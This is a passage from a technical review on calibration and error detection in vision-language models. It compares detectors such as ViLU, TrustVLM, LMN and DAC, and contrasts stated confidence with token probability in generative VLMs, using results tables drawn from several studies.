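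The number of labels can't fully explain the differences in AUROC. On Flowers102, ViLU's own paper reported an AUROC 11 points higher than the 16-per-class run, but it can't have used more than about five times as many images, because the dataset has only about 8,200. Differences in training probably contributed. ICPE provides stronger evidence. The official Flowers102 training data has at most 20 images per class, so ICPE used about as many labels as LMN, yet its AUROC was nine points higher. Fitting simple distributions to the embeddings may therefore be a better use of a small labelled set than training a network from scratch. Testing ICPE and LMN on the same labelled images would settle this, but none of the studies did so.

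Comparing final AUROCs can be misleading when the baselines differ. On EuroSAT with CLIP ViT-B/32, TrustVLM had an AUROC of 78.9% and LMN had 78.8%. MSP had 76.4% in the TrustVLM study but 65.0% in the LMN study, so TrustVLM gained 2.5 points over MSP and LMN gained 13.8. CLIP's accuracy also differed between the studies, perhaps because they used different prompts.

Some of the published baselines also contain apparent copying errors:

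- **CLIP ViT-B/16 in the ICPE study.** The results for MSP, entropy and plain cosine similarity on ImageNet, Flowers102 and Food101 are identical to those for SigLIP. On Flowers102, MSP has an AUROC of 93.5% in these rows but 85.9% in the tests by Dong and colleagues. ICPE's gain over CLIP's confidence is therefore probably larger than the table implies.
- **CUB in the LMN study.** Huang and colleagues compare the parts of their loss in a separate table, where the two FPR90 values for plain CLIP are 0.839 and 0.758. In the main table these are its AUPR values, and its FPR90 values are 0.767 and 0.554. LMN's own FPR90 for accepting wrong labels also differs, at 0.602 in one table and 0.756 in the other. The AUROCs agree, so they are the safer figures to use for CUB.

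### Whether the new scores are calibrated

A detector can rank errors well without producing a usable probability, and these studies give little evidence about calibration. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report the calibration error of their scores. TrustVLM's score can reach 2, so it can't be used directly as a probability. ICPE's score stays between 0 and 1, but it averages two probabilities that can both be badly miscalibrated.

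Huang and colleagues evaluate LMN by AUROC, AUPR and FPR90. Their reliability diagrams for RESISC45 show that training moved the curve towards the target $\Psi$. That target deliberately differs from perfect calibration, so LMN's confidence shouldn't replace a calibrated confidence score.

Lafon and colleagues claim that ViLU is well calibrated, citing a histogram in which most wrong labels have scores near 1 and most right labels have scores near 0. This shows good separation, but calibration requires, for example, that 90% of the labels with a score of 0.9 be wrong, which the histogram can't show.

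ViLU's loss even makes some miscalibration likely. If a label has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the weighted loss is lowest at

$$\hat y = \frac{w\,e}{w\,e + 1 - e},$$

which equals $e$ only when $w=1$. The formula for $w$ simplifies to minus the logarithm of CLIP's error rate. On CIFAR-10, where CLIP is wrong 11.7% of the time, $w$ is about 2.1, and a label with a 20% chance of being wrong should get a score of 0.35. On Aircraft, where CLIP is wrong 82% of the time, $w$ is about 0.2, and a label with a 50% chance of being wrong should get 0.17.

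For a fixed $w$, this distortion doesn't change the ranking, because $\hat y$ always rises with $e$. Computing $\hat y/(\hat y + w(1-\hat y))$ reverses it. The result could still be miscalibrated if the network has overfitted its training images, so a user who wants a probability of error should check it on separate labelled images.

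## Do calibration and detection hold up on new classes and shifted images?

A temperature fitted on zero-shot CLIP usually also works for new classes and new kinds of images, but one fitted after prompt tuning can make calibration on new classes worse. Detectors trained on labelled images lose much of their advantage over maximum softmax probability (MSP) when tested on classes or images unlike their training data.

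VLMs are especially exposed to this problem because a user can add a class by typing its name. Suppose someone fits a temperature and a detector on labelled photographs of dogs and wolves, then adds "okapi" to the list of class names without any labelled okapis. The okapi is a new class but not an unknown one, because its name is on the list and CLIP can classify it correctly. Image style can also change while the class names stay the same, for example from photographs to sketches. A method that copes with new classes may still fail on sketches, and vice versa.

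### Why a temperature can fail after prompt tuning

LeVine et al. and Tu et al. found that a temperature fitted on ImageNet also improved zero-shot CLIP's calibration on other classes. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) tested whether this still holds after prompt tuning. The study split the classes in each of 11 datasets into two groups, tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on 16 labelled images per class from one group, and measured ECE on both. The tuned models tended to be underconfident on the trained classes and overconfident on the new ones.

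These two errors need opposite corrections. A temperature below 1 reduces underconfidence on the trained classes, but it raises confidence on all classes and so worsens overconfidence on the new ones. The table shows the ECE for ProDA and CoOp, two methods that learn prompts from labelled images.

| Tuning method and data | Classes tested | No scaling | $T$ fitted on trained classes | $T$ fitted on new classes |
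|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProDA, ImageNet | trained | 4.82% | 1.94% | not reported |
| ProDA, ImageNet | new | 1.59% | 3.90% | not reported |
| CoOp, average of 11 datasets | trained | 2.95% | 2.57% | 13.05% |
| CoOp, average of 11 datasets | new | 13.84% | 12.95% | 7.56% |

With ProDA, the new classes were already well calibrated, and the temperature fitted on the trained classes more than doubled their ECE. With CoOp, a temperature fitted the same way made little difference to calibration on the new classes. A temperature fitted on labelled images of the new classes nearly halved their ECE, but it made calibration on the trained classes four times worse. No single temperature therefore works well for a user whose list contains both kinds of class.

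### Using the class names to set the temperature

Wang and colleagues propose Distance-Aware Calibration (DAC), which gives each new class its own temperature without needing images of that class. Prompt tuning moves the text embeddings of the classes, and DAC relies on this shift. On a dataset of car models, the tuned CLIP was more overconfident about new classes whose text embeddings were further from those of the trained classes.

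For each new class $c$, DAC finds the five nearest trained classes and averages their distances from $c$. It does this once with the original prompt, giving $d_c$, and once with the tuned prompt, giving $d'_c$. The class's score is

$$\gamma(c) = \frac{\exp(-d'_c)}{\exp(-d_c)} = \exp(d_c-d'_c).$$

When the tuned model predicts class $c$, DAC multiplies all of the image's logits by $\gamma(c)$, which is the same as using a temperature of $\exp(d'_c-d_c)$. This doesn't change the predicted label. Trained classes have $\gamma = 1$, so their calibration stays the same.

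Suppose "dog" is a new class whose average distance from its nearest trained classes grew from 0.6 to 1.0 during tuning. Then $\gamma$ is 0.67 and the temperature is about 1.5, which would lower the model's confidence on the earlier dog photograph from 0.88 to 0.79.

The next table shows the average ECE on new classes for seven tuning methods.

| Tuning method | Before DAC | After DAC |
|---|---|---|
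| CoOp | 13.84% | 7.00% |
| CoCoOp | 6.29% | 4.82% |
| MaPLe | 5.77% | 4.61% |
| KgCoOp | 4.36% | 4.32% |
| ProDA | 4.27% | 3.99% |
| ProGrad | 4.22% | 3.74% |
| PromptSRC | 3.84% | 3.63% |

DAC lowered the average ECE for every method, but the reduction was large only for CoOp. KgCoOp and PromptSRC limit how much tuning can change the model, which leaves DAC little to correct. CoOp's results also varied by dataset. Its ECE fell from 26.9% to 10.5% on textures (DTD) but stayed at 1.8% on pet breeds. On aircraft types, its ECE was still 17.4% after DAC, down from 28.4%.

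For CoOp, DAC did slightly better than the temperature fitted on labelled images of the new classes (7.00% against 7.56%). This suggests that each new class needs a different correction, although the improvement is small. After full fine-tuning of both encoders, DAC also lowered the average ECE on new classes from 13.3% to 10.4%.

Images can add information that the class names lack. Density-ratio calibration adjusts confidence based on how close an image is to other images. For CoOp on ImageNet's new classes, this method lowered the ECE from 10.7% to 8.1%, DAC lowered it to 5.7%, and the two together lowered it to 3.3%. But density-ratio calibration raised the measured inference time from 0.12 to about 16 seconds, while DAC alone took 0.13 seconds.

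DAC could also affect error detection, because it lowers confidence more for some predicted classes than for others and so can change how images rank by confidence. If the classes that moved furthest are also the ones CLIP gets wrong most often, this should help find errors. Wang and colleagues measured only calibration, so the effect on detection is unknown.

### Keeping the text embeddings in place during tuning

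*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces dynamic outlier regularization (DOR), which tries to prevent miscalibration during prompt tuning instead of correcting it afterwards. While the prompt is tuned on the training classes, DOR penalizes shifts in the text embeddings of other words away from their positions in zero-shot CLIP. The embedding of a new class with a name related to those words should then stay close to its original position too.

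The extra words are nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words and their relations. DOR picks nouns related to the trained classes that don't overlap with them. For aircraft classes such as the A380 and the ATR-72, the extra words include "air transport" and "military plane". Holding the trained classes themselves in place would work against the tuning, and the paper finds that it can reduce their accuracy and worsen their calibration. DOR keeps changing the set of nouns because the prompt could overfit a fixed set.

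The paper reports that related nouns reduce calibration error while preserving performance on the trained classes. Unlike DAC, DOR changes the tuned prompt, so it can change the predicted labels.

### Detecting errors on new classes

Huang and colleagues fitted DOR and their own detector, LMN, on a random subset of each dataset's classes, then tested them on the rest, for which neither method had labelled images. LMN is the small network that gives each image its own temperature. The second column below shows LMN's AUROC gain over MSP in the main experiment, where it had labelled images of every class. The other columns give AUROCs on the new classes.

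| Dataset | LMN's gain with every class labelled | MSP, new classes | DOR, new classes | LMN, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 13.8 points | 60.8% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| MNIST | 10.2 points | 85.4% | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| DTD | 4.0 points | 76.0% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| RESISC45 | 2.9 points | 78.0% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Flowers102 | 2.2 points | 85.3% | 84.7% | 85.8% |
| CUB | 0.5 points | 78.9% | 77.9% | 79.0% |
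| Average | 5.6 points | 77.4% | 76.6% | 77.9% |

LMN's average gain shrank from 5.6 points to 0.5. LMN still helped on all six datasets, so some of the benefit probably carries over, but it is too small to matter much in practice. On CUB, a threshold that accepted 90% of the correct labels let through slightly more errors with LMN than with MSP (65.3% against 64.1%).

This is probably because LMN mostly learns which classes CLIP tends to get wrong. Huang and colleagues show that CLIP predicts some textures and flowers far too often, and they include the predicted class's text embedding in LMN's input so that it can learn these biases. Learning that CLIP predicts "daisy" too often doesn't help with a class that had no labelled images. This would also explain why the largest gains, on EuroSAT and MNIST, nearly vanished. Those datasets have only ten classes, so biases in a few classes can account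 for many errors.

DOR had a lower AUROC than zero-shot CLIP on every dataset, by 0.8 points on average. This doesn't show that better calibration harmed detection, because the comparison includes neither plain CoOp nor ECE. DOR works on top of CoOp, so the drop in AUROC could come from prompt tuning. Tuning may also have changed which images were misclassified.

### Training a detector on captions

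ViLU, the detector of Lafon and colleagues, accepts any list of texts, so a single version trained on varied captions might work everywhere. It works well on new captions from the same source. After training on CC12M, ViLU was tested on held-out image-caption pairs with 1,024 candidate captions per image. It accepted 25% of the errors at a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct matches, compared with 59% for MSP. With 32,768 candidates, a much harder task, the figures were 40% and 67%.

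Most of this advantage disappeared when Lafon and colleagues applied the CC12M detector to 12 classification datasets, where both the texts and the images came from new sources. For these tests they added CLIP's own confidence to ViLU's inputs, because they found this improved transfer. They also trained another version on the pooled training sets of the 12 datasets, turning each class name into a caption. The table gives the FPR95 for each version (lower is better).

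| Dataset | MSP | ViLU trained on CC12M | ViLU trained on pooled datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 68.7% | 48.8% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.3% | 59.9% | 50.3% |
| UCF101 | 68.9% | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| SUN397 | 75.9% | 72.7% | 81.0% |
| EuroSAT | 87.6% | 85.7% | 91.3% |
| Pets | 59.9% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| Flowers102 | 68.0% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Aircraft | 82.9% | 82.3% | 80.3% |
| DTD | 77.9% | 78.2% | 75.2% |
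| CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| Food101 | 63.3% | 67.4% | 36.2% |
| Cars | 73.4% | 84.1% | 76.4% |
| Average | 70.5% | 68.6% | 63.1% |

The detector trained on CC12M is worse than MSP on four of the 12 datasets, although Lafon and colleagues write that it beats MSP on all of them. It is better on average, but without Caltech101 the averages would be nearly equal. On EuroSAT, ViLU's FPR95 was 85.7% after training on CC12M, compared with 4.4% after training on EuroSAT itself.

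Image-only predictors did much worse in the same transfer test, with an average FPR95 of 89.1%. They ignore the class names, so they have little useful information when both the classes and the images change.

The pooled version was trained on every class in the test, so its results don't measure performance on new classes, but they do show that covering the right classes isn't enough. Its average of 63.1% is much worse than the 28.5% ViLU averages when trained on each dataset separately, and it does worse than MSP on five of the datasets. Mixing the datasets may have made the training task too easy. If a batch contains a Siberian husky alongside aircraft, dishes and satellite images, the detector gets little training in detecting when CLIP has confused similar dogs.

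### Detecting errors on shifted images

The ImageNet variants keep ImageNet's class names but change the images. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs from a different source. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R test a change of style, the first with black-and-white sketches and the second with renditions. The images in ImageNet-A are unusual more for their difficulty than their style.

Dong and colleagues tested their prototype-based detector, TrustVLM, on these variants in two ways. In the first test, they made the prototypes by averaging labelled images from each variant and evaluated on the remaining images. In the second, they made all the prototypes from ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table shows the change in AUROC compared with MSP, using CLIP ViT-B/16 and the DINOv2 encoder.

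| Test images | Prototypes from the variant | Prototypes from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +1.6 points | +1.7 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +3.6 points | +1.6 points |
| ImageNet-R | +0.5 points | +0.2 points |
| ImageNet-A | +2.5 points | −0.2 points |

ImageNet photographs worked as well as V2's own images, which are also ordinary photographs. They gave less than half the gain on sketches and no gain on ImageNet-A. An average of typical photographs is probably a poor reference for a sketch or a very unusual photograph. On ImageNet-A, AURC (multiplied by 1,000) rose from 316 to 324 although AUROC barely changed, which suggests that a few errors moved close to the top of the ranking.

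The gain also depends on the VLM. With prototypes from each test set, TrustVLM raised the average AUROC over ImageNet and its four variants by 4.7 points for CLIP ResNet-50, 2.1 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.9 for SigLIP. The prototypes added less when the model's own confidence was already better at ranking errors below correct predictions.

Huang and colleagues trained LMN on ImageNet's validation images and tested it on two of the variants. AUROC rose from 65.7% to 68.2% on ImageNet-A and from 80.5% to 81.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. LMN therefore still helps somewhat when only the images change, but detection on ImageNet-A remains poor. Catching 90% of the errors there with LMN also means flagging 72% of the correct labels, compared with 74% with MSP.

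The Brier score fell from 0.814 to 0.796 on ImageNet-A and from 0.732 to 0.721 on ImageNet-Sketch. These are almost certainly multiclass scores, because a binary score of 0.8 would mean that CLIP was confidently wrong about most images. Huang and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of competitive calibration, but LMN's improved ranking could explain the fall even if calibration did not improve.

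Tu and colleagues found low ECE on shifted images with ImageNet temperatures, which suggests that zero-shot calibration holds up fairly well when image style changes. DAC cannot adjust to such a change, because its temperatures depend only on text and are the same for a photograph and a sketch.

ViLU and TrustVLM have two shifted test sets in common, which allows a rough comparison of FPR95.

| Score and source of labels | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
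|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ViLU study | 71.3% | 71.7% | 70.9% |
| ViLU, ImageNet | 47.4% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| ViLU, ImageNet and 5 variant images per class | – | 52.7% | 54.4% |
| MSP, TrustVLM study | 72.9% | 71.3% | 70.3% |
| TrustVLM, ImageNet | 64.5% | 64.8% | 65.6% |
| TrustVLM, variant images | – | 66.0% | 59.0% |

ViLU kept most of its large advantage over MSP on new photographs but did worse than MSP on sketches. TrustVLM gained less on photographs but still helped on sketches. ViLU recovered after Lafon and colleagues trained it further on five labelled sketches per class (5,000 in total). The studies used different versions of CLIP and different amounts of labelled data, but their MSP results are close enough to make the contrast between ViLU and TrustVLM on sketches credible.

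### What each method needs from a new class or style

| Method | For a new class | For a new image style |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | nothing | nothing |
| DAC | the class name | cannot adjust |
| DOR | nothing after tuning | no adjustment for images |
| TrustVLM | at least one labelled image | works without new labels, but better with them |
| LMN and ViLU | no labels, if the learned pattern carries over | no labels, if the learned pattern carries over |

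TrustVLM can't leave out the image similarity for a class that has no prototype. An "okapi" prediction could then never score above 1, so a threshold of 1.5 would flag every such prediction. ICPE also needs labelled images of every class.

The evidence favours zero-shot CLIP with a single temperature for calibrated confidence on new classes. CoOp's average ECE is 7.0% even after DAC, compared with 4.4% for zero-shot CLIP in a separate study of new classes on 11 datasets. If the model already uses CoOp prompts, DAC is well worth adding because it needs only class names and takes almost no time. DAC makes little difference for tuning methods that already calibrate well on new classes.

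For error detection, MSP is the safest choice when no labelled images of the new classes are available. LMN gained almost nothing over it, and the CC12M version of ViLU could be much worse, as on Cars. TrustVLM becomes usable with a few labelled images per class. TrustVLM, LMN and ViLU have not been tested together on the same new classes, so their ranking there is unknown. For shifted images, a small labelled sample in the new style can reveal a failure like ViLU's on sketches and help correct it, even if the detector already has thousands of photographs.

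## Does the same gap appear in models that write their answers?

The same gap appears in generative VLMs, which answer questions about images in words. Their confidence can match their accuracy on average but still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence can also be measured in several ways, and the best-calibrated measure is often not the one that detects the most errors.

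### Where the confidence comes from

A generative VLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. There is no fixed list of answers, and several wordings can be right. Suppose a model would describe a picture of a sofa as "sofa" with probability 0.45, "couch" with 0.40 and "chair" with 0.15. The model would write a correct answer 85% of the time, but the answer "sofa" has a probability of only 0.45.

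| Confidence measure | How it works | What temperature scaling can change |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens | values and ranking |
| Perplexity or mean token entropy | average the uncertainty over the answer's tokens | values and ranking |
| Probability of "yes" | ask the model whether its answer is right and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" | values only |
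| Agreement | generate several answers and take the share that match the most common one | values only |
| Stated confidence | ask the model to write a percentage | values only |
| Correctness model | train a second model to predict whether the answer is right | values only |

Sequence probability penalizes long answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a four-token answer has a probability of 0.66, while a one-token answer has 0.9. Averaging over the tokens reduces this problem.

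Temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence when it acts on the token logits, as it can with CLIP's class logits. The last four measures each give one number per answer. Rescaling a stated confidence $s$ means converting it to the logit $\ln(s/(1-s))$, dividing by $T$ and converting it back. This keeps the ranking the same, and a stated 100% stays at 100% at every temperature.

Some studies give the model a list of options and read only the probabilities of the option labels. The model then works as an ordinary classifier, and temperature scaling affects it the same way it affects CLIP.

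### Abstaining from visual questions

Early work on this problem used models that still chose from a fixed vocabulary of answers. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) measured coverage, the share of questions such models could answer while keeping the error rate low. The table shows the coverage of CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the paper's four models, at three error rates.

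| Confidence score | 1% errors | 5% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 6.8% | 34.1% | 82.3% |
| The same after vector scaling | 12.4% | 36.0% | 82.5% |
| Learned selector | 15.7% | 37.9% | 82.7% |
| Perfect ranking | 65.7% | 71.9% | 87.5% |

For one model, vector scaling nearly doubled coverage at a 1% error rate. Accuracy stayed at 70%, so the gain came from better ranking of answers by confidence. Calibration clearly helped error detection here, but the other three models gained only 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points of coverage at the same error rate.

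Whitehead and colleagues left out temperature scaling because they wrongly believed it could not change the ranking. Vector scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so temperature scaling alone might have produced part of the gain.

The selector is a small network that predicts correctness from representations of the image, the question and the answer, similar to what ViLU later did for CLIP. Answers could be partly correct, because ten people had answered each question and a model's answer earned full credit only if it matched at least four of theirs. On a separate set of questions, a selector that predicted this credit reached 12.9% coverage at a 1% error rate, compared with 6.5% for one that predicted only right or wrong.

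### Stated confidence and token probability in small models

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared two kinds of confidence in Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, which have about two billion parameters each. Each model had to choose the right dish from four options for 100 photographs from Food101. Ferdous tested the original photographs and versions altered with compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation or a loss of resolution, each at three strengths. This made 19 conditions and 3,800 answers across the two models.

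Stated confidence was a number from 0 to 100 that the model wrote after its answer. Internal confidence was the average probability of the answer's tokens. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence was between 87% and 90% in every condition, so the damage hardly affected it. The table shows the AUROC of both measures for Qwen2-VL in some of the conditions.

| Photographs | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
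|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 49% | 92% |
| Moderate loss of resolution | 5 | 60% | 97% |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 57% | 96% |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 61% | 92% |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 50% | 95% |
| Severe glare | 13 | 69% | 91% |
| Severe low light | 78 | 68% | 62% |

The result for the original photographs is based on a single error, so the AUROC of 92% means only that about 91 of the 99 right answers had higher internal confidence than the one wrong answer. Ferdous calls the difference between the measures statistically robust in four conditions, but each of those has only one error. The four conditions in the table with five to eight errors are better evidence. The measures' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap there either, and internal confidence scores much higher in all four.

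This difference is hard to see in ECE, which was roughly 2% to 12% for both measures in most conditions, because the model was nearly always right and both measures were high. In severe low light, accuracy fell to 22%, and ECE rose to 65% for stated confidence and 61% for internal confidence.

When asked for its confidence, SmolVLM gave a usable number in only one of 15 attempts with three prompts. Other models have this problem too. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) asked for a number in a second step and got none for 4% to 11% of the answers. SmolVLM's internal confidence had an AUROC between 54% and 96%, but many of these figures also depend on a few errors. With severe glare, which caused 26 errors, the AUROC was 67%.

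### Temperature scaling on a nearly constant confidence

Ferdous also applied temperature scaling to Qwen2-VL's stated confidence, using a temperature of 0.5 fitted on original photographs. This raises a stated confidence of 90% to 98.8%, close to the model's accuracy of 99%. ECE on the original photographs fell from 9.0% to 0.2%. ECE fell in 14 of the 19 conditions and rose in five. The largest rise was in severe low light, from 65.0% to 75.6%.

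Ferdous attributes this failure to a lack of information, arguing that scaling a nearly constant signal can't make it separate right answers from wrong ones. This is correct about ranking, since AUROC must stay the same in every condition, including those where ECE improved.

ECE rose in low light because the fitted temperature increased confidence while accuracy fell sharply. The lack of information in the stated confidence doesn't explain the rise, since stated confidence was just as constant in the conditions where ECE fell. A temperature fitted on dark photographs would have lowered confidence, although it couldn't have taken a stated 87% below 50%. Platt scaling, which also adds a shift, could have lowered average confidence to 22%. That would have greatly improved calibration without improving the ranking.

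In severe low light, stated confidence also distinguished correct answers from errors better than chance, but not well enough to detect errors reliably. Its AUROC was 68%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 80%.

### Stated confidence in larger models

Larger models show a similar difference between stated confidence and token probability. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) compared the two for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on three sets of results. In all six comparisons, stated confidence had the lower ECE, but token probability was better at detecting errors, as measured by AUROC. In one of them, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an ECE of 6.0% and an AUROC of 69.7%, while its token probability had an ECE of 7.6% and an AUROC of 91.3%.

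These models date from 2024, but newer ones also have the problem. Yang, Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL's stated confidence on ten benchmarks in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026). On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require everyday knowledge, the 4B model had an ECE of only 2.2% but an AUROC of 58.4%. Its averages over all ten benchmarks were poor on both measures, with an ECE of 43.2% and an AUROC of 53.7%.

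Training can improve both ECE and AUROC. *VL-Calibration* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to state separate confidences for its perception of the image and its reasoning. This changes the model's weights, so it isn't a post-hoc method. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it lowered the 4B model's average ECE to 11.6% and raised its average AUROC to 76.4%. On A-OKVQA, AUROC rose by 11 points while ECE fell by only half a point, so measuring ECE alone would have missed most of the benefit.

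Yang and colleagues nevertheless object that the stated confidence depends too little on the model's written reasoning. They looked for phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" and measured confidence before and after each one. In the untrained 4B model, confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. When they prevented the calibrated model from using any of its written reasoning, its average confidence rose slightly.

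This is a fair criticism of using stated confidence to check reasoning, but it matters less for finding wrong answers, since AUROC improved substantially after training. Stated confidence can rank a model's answers fairly well if it depends on how hard the question is, even if it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. Such a score would be most likely to miss a careless mistake on an easy question.

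Stated confidence sometimes separates right answers from wrong ones very well. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 96.6% for Gemini on 273 tasks that involved locating items on a screen. The stated scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and 95% of the answers in the high group were right, compared with 2% in the low group. This was the highest AUROC among the closed models and datasets in that comparison, so it isn't typical.

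Better calibration in newer models doesn't guarantee better ranking. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which covers reasoning and agent tasks, not images specifically, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an ECE between 2.5% and 7.5% in three sets of results, while its AUROC ranged from 67.0% to 85.1%. According to the same paper, some calibrators get an ECE near zero by flattening the scores until they resemble Model A's.

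### What happens when the model reasons first

Token probability detects errors well in short, direct answers, but much less well when a model reasons before answering. Welch and colleagues tested four models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) to measure how well a score ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong. The PRR compares how much the error rate falls when the least certain answers are rejected with how much it would fall under a perfect ranking. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

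The table shows the PRR for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the figure without reasoning first. The accuracy column refers to a single generated answer.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Sequence probability | Probability of "yes" | Agreement of ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
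| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert questions) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

Sequence probability lost about half to three-quarters of its PRR. Perplexity and mean token entropy, which also use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, got worse on all four benchmarks. The effect can be stronger in a model trained to reason. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.01 on MathVista, which is essentially random.

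According to Welch and colleagues, this happens because the reasoning often reaches a conclusion before the final answer begins. If the reasoning ends with "so the animal is a zebra", the answer "zebra" is easy to predict whether or not it is right. Its high token probability then shows that the answer agrees with the reasoning.

A test of this explanation used about 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the model's reasoning contained its final answer. The PRR of sequence probability was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking every mention of the answer in the reasoning raised the PRR to 0.48, even though the answers stayed the same. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is strong evidence that repeating the answer causes much of the drop in PRR.

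Agreement was the measure least harmed by reasoning. Across the four models, reasoning improved its PRR on all three question-answering benchmarks, but on Oxford Pets its PRR fell for every model. Generating ten answers also takes much more compute than generating one, especially when each includes long reasoning. The probability of "yes" takes less compute, and for Qwen3-VL-8B reasoning harmed it less than sequence probability, but its results varied more across models and tasks.

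For Qwen3-VL-8B, answering without reasoning and using sequence probability worked best on Oxford Pets and OK-VQA. This gave higher accuracy than a single answer with reasoning and a better PRR than agreement, and it used much less compute. Agreement is more useful on tasks such as MathVista, where reasoning makes the answers more accurate.

Welch and colleagues give two reasons for preferring ranking metrics to ECE. Many useful scores, such as perplexity, aren't probabilities and therefore have no meaningful ECE, and calibrated confidence scores can still rank answers poorly. Their results on Oxford Pets illustrate the second point, since reasoning improved the ECE of agreement but lowered its PRR for all four models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, ECE fell from 14.3% to 10.3% while PRR fell by half.

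### Comparing several models on video questions

Agreement can also be measured across different models. Ren and Chandra (2026), in *Target-Checked Reliability Score Refinement for Video Question Answering*, used Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-2 to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They ran each model on four selections of frames, including a denser selection and one in reverse order. They then used logistic regression on the probabilities from all 12 runs to predict whether a model's original answer was right.

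They trained this score on labelled questions from half of the videos and tested it on the other half. For each model, they replaced the original confidence with this score only if doing so reliably lowered AURC on the labelled videos. The answers stayed the same. In the final tests, AURC fell by an average of 16.6% on HERBench and 18.9% on Perception Test. Among the most confident half of the answers, the error rate fell from 37.3% to 30.8% on HERBench and from 14.8% to 8.3% on Perception Test.

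The HERBench results also show how little ECE can reveal about ranking.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Reduction in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 18.5% | 71.6% | – |
| Regression on one model's confidence | 4.9% | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| Regression on all 12 runs | 4.7% | 79.9% | 16.6% |

The two regressions are almost equally well calibrated, but only the one with information from other models improves the ranking noticeably. Most of the useful information came from comparing models. Using four frame selections from the answering model alone reduced AURC by less than 2% on either test.

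The regression on one model's confidence didn't improve calibration on every benchmark. On Perception Test, it raised ECE from 12.9% to 14.5%, probably because training gave right and wrong answers equal total weight. This weighting distorts the probabilities little on HERBench, where the models were right 47% of the time, but more on Perception Test, where they were right 67% of the time.

The method needs labelled questions from the new dataset because an earlier version without them failed. That version worked on two benchmarks, but it lowered AURC by only 0.1% on Video-MME-v2 and made the ranking worse for at least one model. The final version still made the ranking 18.6% worse on one of HERBench's 12 tasks. The HERBench test covers only 34 videos, and neither test includes free-text answers.

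Models that share the same expectations can agree on a wrong answer. Ren and Chandra tested three models on 178 questions about videos that contradicted normal expectations, such as a reversed event. When all three models agreed on an answer, it was wrong 85% of the time.

### What carries over from CLIP

The distinction between calibration and ranking applies fully to models that write their answers, and information beyond a single confidence score is still useful. Learned detectors are also sensitive to new data, so a user still has to check them on labelled examples from the actual task.

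Token probability is a less dependable default than CLIP's maximum softmax probability. It can work well for direct answers, but when a prompt asks for reasoning, the same model's token probabilities may no longer rank correct answers above wrong ones. Users therefore have to test it with the prompt and answer format that the system will use.

A temperature fitted for stated confidence may also carry over less well to new kinds of images than one fitted for CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP often stays fairly well calibrated on such images after temperature scaling, which requires its confidence to fall when its accuracy falls. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence barely changed when its accuracy dropped from 99% on the original photographs to 22% on the dark ones, so no single temperature could calibrate it on both.

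## Which decisions need calibrated confidence, which need good ranking, and can one system supply both?

Users need calibrated confidence when they weigh the chance of an error against a cost, but a good ranking is enough for choosing a fixed number of images to review. One system can supply both if the user converts a detector's score into a probability, but the conversion requires labelled images that no earlier step has used.

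### A review budget and a review cost

Suppose a VLM labels 1,000 images, and its scores put them into three groups.

| Score | Images | Right labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 594 | 6 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| 0.50 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |

The score ranks the labels well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but it is badly overconfident in the two lower groups.

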